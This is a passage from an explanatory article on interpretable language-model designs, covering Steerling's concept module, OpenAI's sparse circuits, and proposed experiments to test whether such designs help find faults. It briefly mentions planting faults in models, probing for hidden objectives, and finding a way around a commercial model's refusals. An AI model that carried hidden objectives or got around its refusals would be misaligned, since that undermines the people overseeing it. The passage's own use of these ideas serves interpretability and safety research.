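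People may also choose concepts that the model doesn't need, or leave out ones it does. Steerling's unnamed concepts are meant to fill the gaps, but somebody has to interpret them after training, as with SAE features. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of Steerling's token scores before instruction training, but this figure is easy to misread because it includes the unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 87.5%, although named concepts contributed only an eighth of the score.

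Even a complete list of names would explain only the last step. If Steerling answered an English question in Russian, the module might show that a concept for Russian was active, but not how the layers below had computed it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered by comparing each one with a hidden token. This method suits Steerling better than most models because hidden tokens were part of its training throughout.

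### What would persuade a frontier developer?

The most convincing evidence would come from training two large models with the same data and budget, only one of which has the readable design. Both would need to go through reinforcement learning, because several of the faults described earlier arose there. If the readable model needed 5% more computation to match the other, a $300 million training run would cost an extra $15 million, which a developer might accept for a clear safety benefit, but if it needed 100 times as much, the run would cost $30 billion.

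The readable model would also have to be easier to debug than an ordinary one. Researchers could plant the same faults in both models and give investigators equal time on each, along with the best existing tools for the ordinary model. The investigators should find more faults in the readable model, and their repairs should survive further training. To check for leakage, researchers could train probes to recover gender or a hidden objective from concepts whose names mention neither.

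OpenAI's plan to study ordinary models through sparse ones would need a less expensive demonstration. In the long-list experiment, a sparse circuit already revealed a mistake that ordinary models also make. A developer would have good reason to pay for a sparse model if it revealed a serious fault in a commercial model, such as a way around its refusals that other tests had missed.
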